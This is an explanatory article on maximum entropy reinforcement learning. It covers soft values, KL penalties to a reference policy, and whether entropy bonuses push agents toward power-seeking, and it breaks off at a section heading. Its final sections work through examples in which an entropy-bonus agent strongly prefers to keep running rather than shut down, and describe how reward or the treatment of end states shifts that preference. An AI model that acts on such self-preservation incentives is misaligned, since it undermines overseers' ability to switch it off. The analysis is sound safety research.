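# Why maximum entropy agents keep their options open, and whether this makes them seek power

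## Reward, entropy and what it means to keep options open

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses one action after another, learns from a numerical reward. Most of the theory concerns agents that maximize only expected reward. A maximum entropy agent maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for the randomness of its own choices. Engineers use the bonus because it helps learning and makes the learned behavior more robust. The bonus also makes the agent prefer a state with many good actions to a state with only one, even when the expected reward is the same, because it can choose randomly among good actions without giving up much reward. To an observer, the agent seems to be keeping its options open, and having options is close to what people mean by power. This matters to research on AI safety, where an old worry is that capable agents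 will gather power almost whatever their goals are.

A robot stands at a fork inside a building. The left corridor leads to one good exit, and the right leads to a hall with ten. In the first case, every exit brings a reward of 1. A reward maximizer has no reason to prefer either side, since it can leave only once and gets 1 whichever way it goes. A maximum entropy agent makes the whole trip as random as possible, so it takes each of the eleven equally good routes to the street with probability 1/11. Ten of those routes begin with a right turn, so it turns right with probability 10/11.

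If the reward at the hall's exits drops to 0.9, the reward maximizer always turns left, but the maximum entropy agent may still turn right most of the time. How often it does so depends on how much weight its designer gives to randomness.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual model for such choices is the Markov decision process, which Taricco (2026) describes in a review, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The model has a set of states (here the fork, the corridor, the hall and the street) and a set of actions available in each state. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, a probability that depends only on the present state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s.

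A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 three steps away counts as 0.9³, or about 0.73. The figures for the robot's building leave out discounting because every route through it ends after two moves.

The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its best policy afterwards. If the hall's exits are worth 0.9, a reward maximizer has Q(fork, left) = 1 and Q(fork, right) = 0.9, so it goes left. It never needs to randomize if it can observe the full state, because some deterministic policy always does as well as any other policy.

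### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If action a has probability π(a), the entropy is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A certain choice has zero entropy. A fair choice among n actions has log n nats, the most that n actions allow: 0.69 for two actions, 2.30 for ten, 6.91 for a thousand. The growth is slow, since a hundred times as many actions only triple the entropy. Nor is the number of actions enough to fix the figure. An agent that picks one of two actions 90% of the time has 0.33 nats, less than half of what a fair coin has.

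Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares a policy with a second one, the reference π₀:

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

The KL divergence between two policies is zero only when they agree. The 90/10 policy has a divergence of 0.37 nats when the reference is a fair coin. When the 90/10 policy is the reference instead, the coin's divergence from it is 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

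In training, an entropy bonus keeps a policy random, while a KL penalty keeps it close to another policy, such as an earlier version of itself or the behavior recorded in a dataset. When the reference policy chooses uniformly among n actions, the two look almost interchangeable, because the KL divergence equals log n minus the entropy (0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 for the 90/10 policy). The log n term matters when the number of available actions varies.

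### The maximum entropy objective

A maximum entropy agent chooses its policy to maximize

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ],

where E stands for the expected value and the sum runs over all time steps t. The weight α is the temperature, the price in reward that the designer puts on one nat of randomness. As α goes to zero the objective turns back into plain reward maximization.

With α = 0.1 and the hall's exits at 0.9, an agent at the fork that would pick evenly among the ten exits gets an entropy bonus of 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23, for a total of 1.13. The corridor gives 1 and no bonus, because it offers no choice. The optimal policy makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q/α), so the agent turns right about 79% of the time. The two sides break even at α ≈ 0.043, and below that the agent mostly goes left. Only the ratio of reward to the temperature α matters, so doubling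 every reward has the same effect on behavior as halving α. Doubling every reward would not change the behavior of a pure reward maximizer.

The maximum entropy agent is drawn to the hall because it counts the entropy it can collect later, and so it favors states where it will be able to act randomly. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this objective with Boltzmann exploration, which also makes better actions more probable but considers randomness only in the present step. With all exits worth 1, a Boltzmann explorer would be equally likely to take either branch at the fork.

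Engineers adopted the objective for other reasons, including exploration. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe the most widely known maximum entropy algorithm and give two practical reasons for using the objective. The agent explores more widely while dropping clearly unpromising courses of action, and it spreads its probability evenly over actions that look equally good instead of committing early to one of them. In their tests this sped up learning considerably.

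The other is robustness. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle that had not been there in training. The policy from ordinary training had learned one route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the maximum entropy policy had learned many and often got around it. They also proved that if an adversary may alter the environment's dynamics within a fixed budget, training with the entropy bonus guarantees a lower bound on the reward the policy still earns. The budget the policy can withstand is at least as large as its entropy. For the guarantee to hold, however, the designer has to train on a more pessimistic reward function than the one the guarantee covers. The experiments also showed robustness only at fairly large temperatures.

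Researchers now use the approach on physical robots. *FastDSAC* (2026) reports training maximum entropy policies entirely in simulation and then running them on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The robot walked backwards under joystick control, and squatted, carried and walked in sequence. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) relies in part on a fast variant of soft actor-critic. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) uses soft actor-critic for a race car, a robot arm and a four-legged robot because it performs competitively without delicate tuning.

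Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) point out in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that most recent work on robot control still uses algorithms without the maximum entropy objective. They add that the entropy bonus can do harm. As with the hall, it can draw an agent to a state simply because many actions there are equally good, even if the state is mediocre.

### What "options" can mean

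The word "options" covers several things, and the hall can offer one of them without the others.

Keeping options open can mean having many available actions. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) call this mobility. The term comes from game-playing, where the number of moves open to a player is a strong rule of thumb for judging positions in Othello and other board games.

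Keeping options open can also mean being able to reach many distinct outcomes. If all ten doors of the hall open onto the same courtyard, the robot has ten actions but only one outcome. Klyubin and colleagues therefore proposed generalizing mobility into empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent can influence the world in ways it can then perceive.

Keeping options open can also mean being able to serve many different goals. Suppose the ten doors lead to ten bare, numbered cells that lock behind the robot. The outcomes are distinct, since the number on the cell shows which door the robot took, but the robot can't charge its battery or deliver a parcel in any of the cells. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines power in terms of goals. Its measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do from a state over many possible reward functions.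 In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) says an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. This definition still relates to goals, because an agent that can bring about everything a rival can, and more, can do at least as well as the rival by any goal.

An entropy bonus rewards available actions, regardless of where they lead. The term H(π) depends only on the probabilities of the actions, so ten doors onto one courtyard give the same bonus as ten doors onto ten cities, provided the rewards are the same. Anyone who argues that maximum entropy agents seek influence over the world therefore needs a further premise, that states with many good actions also lead to many outcomes or serve many goals. This premise is plausible on an open plain, where every direction leads somewhere different, but false in the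 courtyard example.

### Options as a means and options as a payment

A reward maximizer can value options too, but only as a means to reward. Turner and colleagues show how with a small calculation in which the reward of each outcome is a random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach one outcome expects a reward of 1/2. An agent that can reach two takes the better one and expects 2/3. Extending the calculation to ten outcomes gives 10/11, about 0.91. All of the gain comes from the chance that a new outcome beats the best of the old ones, and that chance shrinks as outcomes are added. An eleventh outcome adds less than 0.01 to the expected reward, which can never exceed 1, whereas the entropy of a choice among equally likely outcomes grows without limit as their number increases.

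These averages are taken over goals that an observer does not know. A reward maximizer that knows its fixed reward function gains from an extra exit only if that exit is better than every existing one. Tarsney proves a general version for agents with randomly generated goals: if one choice leaves open everything that another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to take the choice with more options. It is not certain to, because its favorite result may be available either way, in which case it would accept no risk to keep the extra options.

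The agent itself may also lack information. Suppose each exit has a 20% chance of being locked, independently of the others, and the robot finds out only on arrival. The corridor is now worth 0.8, while the hall is worth very nearly 0.9 because its ten doors are almost never all locked. Even a reward maximizer with no entropy bonus therefore turns right, into the hall.

A maximum entropy agent has this reason as well, plus another one: it receives a bonus of up to α log 10 for acting randomly in the hall, even if no door in the building is ever locked. This bonus can be sensible engineering. Nobody can list in advance every obstacle that a robot will meet, so the designer rewards it for knowing spare routes and hopes that some of them will be needed.

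*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that receive no external reward. They maximize only the entropy of their future actions and, in some versions, of the resulting states. Food would ordinarily be a reward, but for these agents it is only a means of staying able to act, because an agent without energy cannot move. If two rooms differ only in the number of available actions, such an agent prefers the room with more.

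Much of the worry about power-seeking is about options as a means to other goals. Power helps with nearly any goal, the argument goes, so agents with nearly any goal will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the conclusion does not follow. Money would help most people with most of their aims, but few rob banks, because they care about other things too. For a catastrophe, agents would also have to pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control.

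An entropy bonus directly rewards an agent for having many good actions, so the agent will pursue them whatever its other goals are. This narrows the gap between "useful" and "pursued". But the bonus rewards having actions rather than influence, and with n actions it is at most α log n per step, which may be far too little to make drastic measures worthwhile.

Raising the temperature also reduces the relative weight of reward in the objective. An agent at a high temperature gives up reward more readily and spreads its choices more widely, so it should be less inclined to take extreme measures for any goal, including taking control of things. Power-seeking pressure here means anything in an objective that makes an agent more likely to choose states from which it can bring about more outcomes. Does softer optimization, whether through a higher temperature or a penalty for departing from a reference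 policy, increase that pressure or reduce it?

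## How the soft value counts near-optimal actions

The soft value V(s) is the largest total of reward and entropy bonus that an agent can expect from state s onwards. It equals the value of the best action plus a premium that grows with the number of other actions that are nearly as good.

### A single choice

Suppose first that the agent chooses only once, among actions with known values Q(a). It may use any probabilities π(a) it likes, and it wants to make

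Σ π(a) Q(a) + α H(π)

as large as possible. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, has a short proof for α = 1, which carries over to any temperature. The expression is strictly concave, so it has a single maximum. At that point its derivative with respect to each π(a) must equal the same constant λ, because the probabilities have to sum to 1:

Q(a) − α log π(a) − α = λ.

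Solving for π(a) gives the softmax policy,

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(a)/α).

Taking logarithms and rearranging, Q(a) − α log π(a) = α log Z for every action a. The agent takes a poor action so rarely that the payment for its rarity exactly makes up for the poor value. The average of the left-hand side over the policy is the quantity the agent set out to maximize, and so

V = α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α).

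This log-sum-exp has a convenient property: adding a constant to every Q adds the same constant to V. The value of the best action can therefore come out of the sum. Write gap(a) for the amount by which action a falls short of the best action in the same state. Then

V = max Q + α log N_eff, with N_eff = Σ exp(−gap(a)/α).

N_eff is the effective number of actions. The best action adds exactly 1 to it, and every other action adds between 0 and 1, depending on how far its Q-value is below the best. An action α below the best adds 0.37, one 3α below adds 0.05, and one 5α below adds less than 0.01. With n actions, N_eff lies between 1 and n, so V lies between max Q and max Q + α log n.

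Suppose an agent at a temperature of 0.1 has three actions worth 1.0, 0.95 and 0.5. The gaps are 0, 0.05 and 0.5, so N_eff = 1 + 0.607 + 0.007 ≈ 1.61 and V ≈ 1 + 0.1 × 0.478 ≈ 1.048. The probability of the best action is always 1/N_eff, here 62%. The agent takes the second action 38% of the time and the third 0.4% of the time. Its average reward is 0.979, so it gives up 0.021 in exchange for an entropy bonus of 0.069. The difference between the two is the premium of 0.048.

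What counts as "near-optimal" depends entirely on the temperature. The same three actions give:

| Temperature α | N_eff | V | Probabilities of the three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.007 | 1.0001 | 99.3%, 0.7%, almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.613 | 1.048 | 62.0%, 37.6%, 0.4% |
| 1 | 2.558 | 1.939 | 39.1%, 37.2%, 23.7% |

Poor actions can still matter if there are enough of them. A thousand actions that are each worth 5α less than the best one add 6.7 to N_eff, and the agent then takes the best action only 13% of the time.

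*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) relates the probability of an action to the value the agent would lose if that action were removed. In the notation used here, the loss is −α log(1 − π(a)). At α = 0.1, removing the best action would lower the agent's soft value by 0.097, removing the second by 0.047, and removing the third by 0.0004. A reward maximizer would lose 0.05 without the best action and nothing without either of the others. So a maximum entropy agent values spare options that it does not need for reward, although this value falls quickly as the spare option gets worse.

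### Choices further ahead

Later choices enter through the action values. In a problem with many steps,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. Q now includes the entropy bonuses still to come as well as the rewards. Together with the log-sum-exp formula this makes up the soft Bellman equation, and Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the softmax of these values is the optimal policy. The equation looks circular, since V depends on Q and Q on V, but Kang shows that computing one from the other over and over shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least γ each time. It therefore has exactly one solution.

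The solution is easiest to read when actions have certain results, nothing is discounted and the task ends after a fixed number of steps. Dividing by α and exponentiating gives

exp(V(s)/α) = Σ exp(r(s, a)/α) × exp(V(s′)/α),

with the sum running over actions. Substituting the same expression for V(s′), and so on to the end of the task, multiplies together the exponentials of the rewards along each path. Since the product of exponentials is the exponential of the sum,

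V(s) = α log Σ exp(return/α),

where the sum now runs over every complete path from s, and the return is the total reward along the path. When all paths earn the same return, V is that return plus α times the logarithm of the number of paths. The agent also chooses each path with probability proportional to exp(return/α). Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts from this last fact and works back to the soft value.

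A delivery robot drives through a grid of one-way streets that run only east and north. The customer lives six blocks east and two blocks north, so there are 28 routes, all equally long. Of these, 21 start east and 7 start north. A maximum entropy agent therefore starts east three times out of four, although north is just as good for the delivery. Going north uses up one of the two northward moves, and once both are gone the robot can only drive straight on. In the mathematics, keeping options open means favoring moves that leave more routes available, even though all 28 routes lead to the same customer.

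Discounting makes the count slightly inexact, because it shrinks V(s′) before the next exponentiation. With γ = 0.9, two successive choices among ten equally good actions count as 10 × 10^0.9 ≈ 79 paths instead of 100.

The entropy bonus accumulates in a task that goes on indefinitely. Suppose ten actions are equally good at every step, with discount factor γ = 0.99 and temperature α = 0.1. Each step adds a bonus of 0.1 × log 10 ≈ 0.23, and the discounted sum is 0.23/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 23. An agent with only one action at every step would get none of this. To reach the region with ten actions, an agent would give up a single immediate reward of 20, or accept 0.2 less reward at every step forever. A temperature that looks negligible beside the reward for one step can therefore still determine where an agent spends its time.

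### Why chance does not count as choice

The soft Bellman equation combines the values of the agent's possible actions with a log-sum-exp, but takes a plain average over the next states the environment might produce. Replacing that average, E[V(s′)], with α log E[exp(V(s′)/α)] would treat chance the same way as choice. Levine derives this version by asking which actions and events were probable, given that everything went well. In this version, a lucky outcome can dominate the calculation even when it is very unlikely.

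For example, a lottery ticket that leads to a state worth 1 with probability 1%, and otherwise to a state worth 0, has an average value of 0.01. At α = 0.1 the other formula gives 0.1 × log(0.01 × e^10 + 0.99) ≈ 0.54, so an agent that used it would choose the ticket over a certain 0.5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the error to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics, and calls the resulting optimism an artifact. Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy vary, which restores the average.

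So randomness that comes from outside earns nothing. Suppose the robot's hall of ten exits has a turntable at the entrance that throws the robot out through a random door. The robot leaves by each door 10% of the time, exactly as it would if it had chosen evenly, but it collects no entropy bonus. (Some of the agents that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe do receive a separate payment for unpredictable state transitions; the ordinary maximum entropy objective has no such term.)

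Pitis argues that an agent has reason to value the choice above the turntable. An agent that makes the choice itself could still deviate, for instance if its estimates of the values had changed, whereas an agent on the turntable has to accept whatever outcome it gets. For this reason, he calls the entropy bonus an option premium. The agent would never have reason to deviate in a fully known and unchanging environment, so the argument seems to depend on the agent having incomplete knowledge or the world being able to change.

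That only shows that the premium should not be negative. Pitis needs further axioms to get its exact size. Under the most important one, the probability of taking an action may depend only on how much value the menu would lose without that action, through the same function for every menu. Together with the other axioms, this implies that the premium is α times the entropy. Pitis acknowledges that the axiom is a strong assumption, and says the designer should choose between the soft and the ordinary Bellman equation by deciding whether the agent should value being able to choose.

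He also notes that the reasoning fails when actions are redundant. If a programmer adds a duplicate of the best of the three actions above, N_eff rises from 1.61 to 2.61 and V from 1.048 to 1.096. The agent then gets that action's result 77% of the time instead of 62%, even though nothing about the world has changed. This is a weakness in any argument from soft value to power, because the size of the premium depends partly on how an engineer happened to divide up the controls.

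### Continuous actions and flat optima

A robot's motor commands are usually continuous, and then an integral takes the place of the sum:

V = α log ∫ exp(Q(a)/α) da.

At low temperatures nearly all of the integral comes from the neighborhood of the best action a*. There Q is approximately a parabola, Q(a) ≈ Q(a*) − ½k(a − a*)², where the curvature k measures how quickly the value drops as the action moves away from the best one. The integrand becomes a bell curve with standard deviation √(α/k), whose area is known, and the result is the Laplace approximation:

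V ≈ Q(a*) + α log √(2πα/k).

The square root takes over the role of N_eff. It is a width, roughly the size of the range of actions that are nearly as good as the best. A flat optimum has a small k and a large width, so it gains; a sharp optimum loses. With d action dimensions, k gives way to the matrix K of (negative) second derivatives, and

V ≈ Q(a*) + (αd/2) log(2πα) − (α/2) log det K.

At α = 0.1 again, a sharp optimum worth 1.0 with k = 1000 has a soft value of about 0.63, and a flat one worth 0.9 with k = 10 has a soft value of about 0.76, so the agent prefers the flat one although its reward is lower. The flat optimum has a hundredth of the curvature and is therefore ten times as wide, which has the same effect as having ten exits instead of one. The two soft values are equal at α ≈ 0.043, the same α as for the corridor and the hall in the robot's building.

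The effect is much larger in more dimensions. For a machine with 20 joints, needing ten times more precision in every joint lowers a posture's soft value by 20 × 0.23 = 4.6 units at the same temperature. This puts delicate maneuvers at a large disadvantage and accounts for some of the trouble that the entropy bonus causes in control tasks.

When the width is less than 1, its logarithm is negative and V falls below the value of the best action. V is guaranteed to be at least max Q only when the list of actions is finite. The width also depends on the units. Measuring a movement in centimeters instead of meters multiplies the width by 100 and adds α log 100 to the entropy bonus at every step. This shifts the values of all states equally if the agent always acts for the same number of steps, but it can matter if the agent can end the task early. The approximation requires a single smooth peak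 away from the limits of the action range. If there are several good peaks, their contributions to the integral add up, as those of separate actions do in the discrete case.

### States where nothing matters

Each gap in N_eff is measured from the best action in the same state, so N_eff doesn't depend on how good that best action is. If ten actions all lead to a result of −5, every gap is zero and N_eff is 10, the maximum for ten actions. If one action leads to a result of 1 and the other nine lead to 0, N_eff is only 1.0004 at α = 0.1. The entropy premium is therefore highest in states where the agent's choice makes no difference to its total.

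This fits badly with the idea that the premium measures power. A person in a control room with ten levers, each of which sets a city on a different course, has enormous influence. But if only one of those courses is good, there is only one near-optimal action and N_eff is about 1. A waiting room with ten equally comfortable chairs has an N_eff of 10. Stakes of any kind lower N_eff because they create differences in value between the actions.

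The soft value also includes max Q, so the agent does not always prefer the waiting room. For a single choice, the premium is at most α log n, or 0.23 in these examples. A state with ten actions worth −5 each has a soft value of −4.77, far below the 1.00 of a state with a single good action. But a state with ten actions worth 0.8 each has a soft value of 1.03, which is slightly higher. A state with many equally good actions can therefore have a higher soft value than one with a better action whenever the difference in reward is less than the premium, and over a long task the premium may be 23.

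Zhang and colleagues describe how this happens in control problems. Once a vehicle has drifted past the point of recovery, all of its actions lead to similarly bad outcomes, so it can act at random and collect the entropy bonus without losing further reward. Staying on course would have required a narrow range of precise actions, which earn very little bonus.

### What remains as the temperature goes to zero

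The premium for one choice is at most α log n, and the total over an endless task is at most α log n/(1 − γ). Both bounds go to zero as α does, so the soft value approaches the ordinary value.

The reward the agent gives up by acting randomly shrinks much faster than that. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) proves that this loss shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ/α), where Δ is the smallest amount by which a suboptimal action falls short of an optimal one. Earlier estimates only bounded the loss by a multiple of α. In the example with three actions, Δ is 0.05, so lowering the temperature α from 0.01 to 0.005 cuts the loss about 150-fold, from 0.0003 to 0.000002.

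When several actions are exactly tied for reward, the entropy bonus still affects how the agent chooses between them, however low the temperature. At the fork in the robot's building, with every exit worth 1, the agent turns toward the hall with probability 10/11 at both α = 0.1 and α = 0.001. The hall's premium is only 0.0023 at the lower temperature, but a softmax policy divides values by α before comparing them, so the probability doesn't change. Müller and Cayci identify the general limit for an agent that is penalized for departing from a reference policy. As the penalty's weight goes to zero, the agent's policy approaches whichever optimal policy is closest to the reference. When the reference is uniform over a fixed set of actions, this is the most random of the optimal policies.

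The limiting policy is uniform over the best actions when there is a single choice, but it can be far from uniform when there are several steps. It is often described as uniform without that qualification, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it in much the same way. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the exception with a problem of three states and two actions. Both actions are optimal in one of the states, yet as the temperature fell, the learned policy put all its probability on one of them. The limiting policy has no variety in that state because that allows more variety on average later.

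The effect can be extreme. Suppose two actions are tied for reward, but the first leaves one good action at every later step, forever, and the second leaves two. With γ = 0.99, the odds that the agent picks the second are more than 10^29 to one at every temperature above zero. Exact ties are rare, but the preference can survive a small difference in reward. If the second action earns 0.001 less total reward, the agent still prefers it as long as α is above about 0.000015. A very low temperature therefore weakens the effect of future options relative to reward, but may not remove it where rewards are nearly equal.

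Jhaveri and colleagues also propose a way to remove this effect, which they call the temperature decoupling gambit. The agent computes its action values at one temperature and chooses actions at a higher one, and the ratio of the first temperature to the second goes to zero as both fall. Future bonuses then become too small to influence the choice. At the fork, an agent that computes values at 0.01 and acts at 0.1 turns toward the hall 56% of the time instead of 91%, and the figure approaches 50% as both temperatures fall in this way. With a uniform reference policy, the limiting policy is uniform over the optimal actions in each state.

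They give a safety reason for this. A designer might assign a low reference probability to an action that the agent should avoid where possible. Under the usual method, the agent may still take that action with high probability if doing so lets it follow the reference policy without penalty for the rest of the task. With decoupled temperatures, the agent takes the action only where it is optimal, and takes it rarely if another optimal action has a higher reference probability.

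## Menu size and shutdown under an entropy bonus and under a reference penalty

A reference penalty subtracts α times the KL divergence of the agent's policy from a fixed reference policy π₀ from the agent's reward at every step. If the reference is uniform, the penalty differs from an entropy bonus only by a term that papers often drop as a constant. This term is harmless in some tasks, but in others it removes the agent's preference for large menus (a menu is the set of actions available in a state) and can reverse its preference between continuing to run and shutting down.

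### Shares instead of counts

For a single choice, the agent now maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − α D(π‖π₀).

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, solve this without calculus. Define

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α).

Taking logarithms gives Q(a) = α log Z + α log(π*(a)/π₀(a)). Substituting this for Q(a) in the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel, and what remains is

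α log Z − α D(π‖π*).

Since a KL divergence is never negative, the best policy is π*, and the soft value is

V = α log Σ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α).

The soft value under an entropy bonus has the same form, except that every action has a weight of 1, so the weights add up to the number of actions. Under a reference penalty, the weights are probabilities that add up to 1, so Z is an average of exp(Q/α) and V can't exceed max Q. V also can't fall below the average Q under the reference policy, because the agent can copy that policy without penalty.

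Taking the best action out of the sum, as before, gives

V = max Q + α log S, with S = Σ π₀(a) exp(−gap(a)/α).

S is roughly the share of reference probability that lies on near-optimal actions. With a uniform reference over n actions it is N_eff/n.

The three actions worth 1.0, 0.95 and 0.5 had N_eff = 1.61 at α = 0.1. With a uniform reference, S is 0.54 and V is 1 + 0.1 × log 0.54 ≈ 0.938, compared with 1.048 under the entropy bonus. The policy is the same in both cases, since a uniform reference cancels out of π*, but the difference in V grows with the temperature. At α = 1, V is 1.94 under the entropy bonus and 0.84 under the reference penalty, which is close to the 0.82 that an agent choosing at random would average.

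The number of good options and the share of options that are good can rank states in opposite orders. Suppose a room has two doors, both worth 1, and a hall has a hundred doors, of which fifty are worth 1 and fifty are disastrous. At α = 0.1, the entropy bonus gives the room a value of 1.07 and the hall 1.39, while a uniform reference penalty gives the room 1.00 and the hall 0.93. The penalized agent still prefers some kinds of freedom to others, but it favors states where the reference policy would seldom go wrong.

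Bad options therefore lower a state's penalized value. Adding a fourth, very bad action to the three above lowers the value from 0.938 to 0.909, although the agent would never take it. Adding a duplicate of the best action raises the value to 0.957 if the designer makes the reference uniform over all four actions. If the designer instead splits the original action's reference probability between the two copies, the value stays at 0.938. An entropy bonus doesn't let the designer correct for redundant controls this way. The designer can also use the reference to forbid an action by giving it zero probability, since taking it would then incur an infinite penalty.

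### When the constant is not constant

If the menu at state s has |A(s)| actions and the reference π₀ is uniform, then D(π‖π₀) = log |A(s)| − H(π), so the two objectives differ by α log |A(s)| at every step.

If every menu has n actions and the process never ends, replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty toward a uniform reference lowers the value of every state by the same amount, α log n/(1 − γ). A softmax policy depends only on differences between values, so the behavior is identical. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) assumes this case when it presents maximum entropy learning as a special case of KL-penalized learning, with a reference that is the same in every state.

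The equivalence fails when menus differ in size. At the fork in the robot's building, with all exits worth 1, the robot went to the hall 91% of the time under the entropy bonus. Under a penalty whose reference policy is uniform in each state, both sides are worth 1 and it goes there half the time. If the hall's exits are worth 0.9, it goes there 27% of the time, compared with 79% under the entropy bonus. With this penalty, the delivery robot in the grid of one-way streets no longer prefers to start east to preserve its choice of routes. It chooses each direction with equal probability wherever both are open.

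Equal menus are not enough if the agent can affect how long it runs. A constant bonus of α log n for T steps adds up to

α log n × (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

With four actions, an entropy weight of α = 0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the maximum discounted entropy bonus is 0.14 for one step, 5.5 for fifty steps and 13.9 for an endless run. An agent that can prolong its run can collect more of this bonus.

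Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use the difference to explain why their reward-free agents maximize entropy rather than minimize a KL divergence. They point out that the equations for the two objectives differ only in their weights. Because the reference probabilities in each state add up to 1, the number of available actions drops out, and states with many actions no longer attract the agent. They add that the −log |A(s)| term penalizes large menus. That is true of the term alone, but when all the actions are equally good, the entropy the agent gains cancels it exactly, so a large menu is at a disadvantage only when some of its actions are poor.

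Without reward, a KL-penalized agent does best by copying the reference, which keeps its penalty at zero at every step. With a uniform reference, it chooses its actions uniformly at random. An end state, meaning a state such as death or shutdown that the agent cannot leave, has only one action, "stay", which also incurs no penalty. Every state therefore has a value of zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that such an agent soon died in their simulated rooms, where it had to find food.

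This argument applies to agents with no reward to gain. A KL-penalized agent that receives reward avoids death whenever dying would reduce that reward, just as an ordinary reward maximizer does. Unlike an entropy bonus, the penalty gives it no separate incentive to stay alive.

### A shutdown example with four actions

An agent has four actions at every step while it runs, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Its actions have no effect and it receives no reward, so it is indifferent among them. Before it starts, it chooses once between running forever and shutting down, which is worth zero.

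Under an entropy bonus, each step of running is worth 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139, and the discounted total is 0.139/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 13.9. The agent would therefore give up as much as 13.9 units of reward to keep running. The whole gain comes from being able to act at random, and the agent has no plans that shutdown would interrupt.

The odds that this agent chooses to run are exp(13.9/0.1), which is 4¹⁰⁰ or about 10⁶⁰ to one. Lowering α does not change the odds when options tie exactly in reward, as they do here, but it reduces how much reward the agent would give up to stay on.

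Now suppose the designer models the switched-off agent as also having four actions, none of which has any effect. The agent can keep choosing among them at random, so shutdown is also worth 13.9 and the gain from running is zero, even though the physical situation is the same as before.

Under a uniform reference penalty, the indifferent agent has no reason to prefer running or shutdown. It incurs no penalty while running, because it can copy the reference, and none after shutdown, when only one action is left. But if the agent has a task that needs one exact action at every step, its policy has a KL divergence of log 4 from the reference. The penalty for running is then 0.139 per step, or 13.9 in total, and the agent prefers shutdown unless the task's reward per step is larger than the penalty. A job of twenty exact steps incurs a total penalty of 2.5, so an agent that can switch itself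 off beforehand will usually do so unless the job's reward is more than 2.5.

The table gives the gain from running rather than shutting down, before any task reward.

| Objective | Treatment of the switched-off agent | Any action will do | One exact action needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | One action | 13.9 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus | Four ineffective actions | 0 | −13.9 |
| Uniform reference penalty | Reference covers only the remaining action | 0 | −13.9 |
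| Uniform reference penalty | Reference still covers four actions, three of them impossible | 13.9 | 0 |

An entropy bonus with four ineffective actions after shutdown gives the same results as a reference penalty with a single action. Conversely, if the reference still spreads its probability over four actions when only "stay" is possible, the switched-off agent is penalized 0.139 per step forever for not acting randomly, and the indifferent agent again gains 13.9 by running. In this example, the results depend on how the designer treats the end state, since either objective can produce either result.

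For a task that looks the same at every step, with the best action earning r, the general formula is short. If shutdown is worth zero, the gain from running is

(r + α log N_eff)/(1 − γ)

under an entropy bonus, and

(r + α log S)/(1 − γ)

under a reference penalty. Log N_eff is never negative and log S is never positive, so the entropy bonus can only favor running and the reference penalty can only favor shutdown. (Some models of human choice use a parameter that subtracts only part of log n, which puts them between the two.)

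A uniform reference is a severe test because every skilled action incurs a large penalty. If the reference already takes the right action 90% of the time, the penalty for the exact task is only 0.011 per step and 1.05 in total. The pull toward shutdown therefore depends on how far the task departs from what the reference policy would do. This matters for language models, where developers often apply the penalty token by token against an earlier version of the model.

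Suppose instead that the agent can shut down at every step, because one of its four actions is an off switch and the other three do nothing. Under the entropy bonus, it presses the switch with a probability of about 3⁻¹⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, at each step. Under the uniform reference penalty, it presses the switch with probability 1/4 at each step, so it lasts four steps on average.

The reference penalty alone gives the agent no incentive to avoid shutdown, but a modest reward for running is enough to make it do so. The penalty for never pressing the switch is only 0.1 × log(4/3) = 0.029 per step. If the agent also receives a reward of 0.05 for every step it is running, the probability that it presses the switch falls from 25% to less than one in a billion.

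### How much an end state should be worth

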